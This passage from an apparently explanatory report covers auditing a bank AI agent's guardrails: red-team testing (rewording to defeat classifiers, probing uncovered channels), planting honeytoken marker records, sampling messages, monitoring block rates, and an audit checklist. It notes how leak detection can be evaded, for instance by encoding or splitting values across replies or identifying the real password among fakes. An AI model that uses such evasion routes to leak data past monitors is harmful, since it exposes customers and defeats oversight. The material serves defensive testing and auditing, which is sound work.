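The bank should therefore tell its expert testers how the guardrail works and let them keep trying after each refusal. It shouldn't turn their results into a failure rate, because their attempts aren't a random sample. It would be more useful to report, for example, that four testers with full documentation spent ten days and found two ways to send a balance to the wrong person. Once the bank has fixed both, the testers should try to defeat the fixes, and the bank should add the two cases to its automated test set.

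When a rule about meaning relies on a classifier, testers should spend their time trying many phrasings, because rewording can defeat the classifier. An approved-recipient list allows or blocks a message regardless of its wording, so testers should instead look for channels the list doesn't cover and ways to change the list itself.

### Planting marker records

Rao and colleagues note that tests before release mostly run in controlled conditions, which can't reproduce the variety of real use. They also found that monitoring after release still lacks established best practices and validated methods, so the bank will have to work out part of its approach itself. IMDA suggests releasing an agent gradually, such as to trained users first or with access only to lower-risk systems.

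Marker records are a fairly old method that carries over well to testing output constraints. A marker record is an invented record that the bank plants among its real data and that should never appear in an output. Security specialists call such decoys honeytokens, and *PHANTOM* (2026) lists dummy database records among the original types. NIST's catalogue of security controls lists the same idea as "tainting". Open Security Architecture's copy of that control, *SI-20 Tainting*, describes it as a way to determine whether data has improperly left an organisation.

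The bank might add 2,000 invented customers to its 2 million real ones. Each invented customer has a unique name, a card number the bank will never issue and an email address it monitors. A small program, separate from the guardrail, searches for these values in outgoing email, network traffic and logs. False alarms should be rare, because nobody has a legitimate reason to ask about these customers. But the bank has to keep the invented customers out of its accounts and its reports to regulators.

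These records detect bulk leaks much better than small ones. If the agent leaks one customer's record at random, the chance that it is a marker is about 0.1%. If it leaks 1,000 records, the chance that at least one is a marker is 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). To catch smaller leaks, the bank can also add a marker value to every real record, in a field that no customer may see, such as the staff notes. A reply that copies the whole field then triggers an alarm, whichever customer's record it came from.

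Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, studied fake passwords and keys placed among real ones in a model's input. If an attacker picks one at random from *m* real and *k* fake ones, the chance of detection is

*k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − β)

where β is the share of leaked fakes that the search misses. With one real password, three fakes and a search that misses nothing, the chance is 75%. It can drop to zero if something tells the attacker which password is real. Text searches can also miss a value that the model has encoded or split across several replies. A month without marker alarms is therefore only weak evidence that nothing leaked.

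### Sampling messages and watching block rates

People also need to review some of the messages that passed. In the base-rate example, the guard missed 100 violations in a million messages. A random sample of 3,000 passed messages would have about a 26% chance of containing any of them. But if all the violations concern investments, the bank can draw its sample from the roughly 48,600 investment messages that passed. Reviewers would then find about six violations in 3,000 messages, enough to estimate that around 100 got through. A smaller sample from other topics would help check whether violations occur there too.

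If reviewers find no violations, the monthly report shouldn't give the violation rate as 0%. *SignalCount* (2026), a system that estimates how many records match a description, calculates an upper limit when its sample contains no matches, so its display can show "fewer than" that number. Similarly, if reviewers found no violations in 3,000 messages, the bank could report a rate of "less than 0.1%".

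Changes in how often a guard blocks messages can reveal a fault sooner than sampling can. If the guard blocks 1.1% of 30,000 daily messages, the bank should expect about 330 blocks a day, and chance alone will rarely shift that by more than about 55. A day with 600 blocks could mean an attack, or a new model whose messages contain more promises. A day with 150 could mean that the guard no longer runs on one of the channels. Staff are more likely to overlook a drop than a rise, because they can mistake it for an improvement.

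Real traffic varies more than chance alone would produce, for example after a fall in the stock market, so the bank should set its alarm limits from its own history, separately for each rule and channel. It also has to decide beforehand what each alarm triggers. IMDA suggests that low-priority alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones may require halting the agent until someone has reviewed them. A marker record in an outgoing email counts as serious.

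### A checklist for auditing the bank agent

Supervisors haven't set a maximum failure rate for guardrails, so an auditor should begin by asking for the bank's own limit for each rule. Most of the other items need records or a live demonstration, because a policy document shows only what the bank intended. Toyoda and colleagues set a good standard for such evidence. They recorded the exact version of each component and counted a refusal as effective only if an independent sensor detected no sign of the refused action.

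The auditor should also add a few unannounced cases, since the bank may have tuned its checks to the cases it already has.

| What the auditor checks | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Each rule is precise enough to test | Its wording, source, owner and tolerated failure rate, with examples on which two compliance officers agree |
| Every channel has a check, or the bank has closed it | Results of sending a marked record through all eight channels, compared with mail, network and storage records |
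| The checks are running now | A forbidden test action that the system refuses while the auditor watches, its log entry, and proof that nothing arrived |
| The bank tested the system it uses | Matching version numbers for the model, prompt, tools and rules in the test report and the live system |
| The bank fixed its thresholds before the final test | A dated record of the thresholds, and proof that nobody used the final cases for tuning |
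| The results support the claimed failure rate | For each rule, the numbers of trials, distinct cases, failures and runs that never reached the risky step, with the sampling method and the 95% bound |
| Legitimate requests get through | The false-positive rate on ordinary messages, and the share of tasks completed with and without the guardrail |
| Skilled people have tried to defeat the checks | The testers' experience, hours and knowledge of the system, with their findings and the results of retesting each fix |
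| A broken check blocks the output | Results of switching off each check in turn in the test environment |
| Refusals don't reveal suspicious activity reports | Replies, delays and transfers for paired invented customers, one with a report and one without |
| Logs don't hold readable card numbers | A search of the logs for a test card number that the auditor has sent through the agent |
| Marker alarms work | The record of a recent deliberate release, including how long staff took to respond |
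| Staff look for missed violations | The sampling plan, the reviewers' verdicts and the resulting estimate for each rule |
| Staff investigate changed block rates | The alarm limits, and the explanation and follow-up for several past alarms, including at least one drop |
| The bank retests after changes | A list of changes to the model, prompt, tools and policy, with a dated test result for each |
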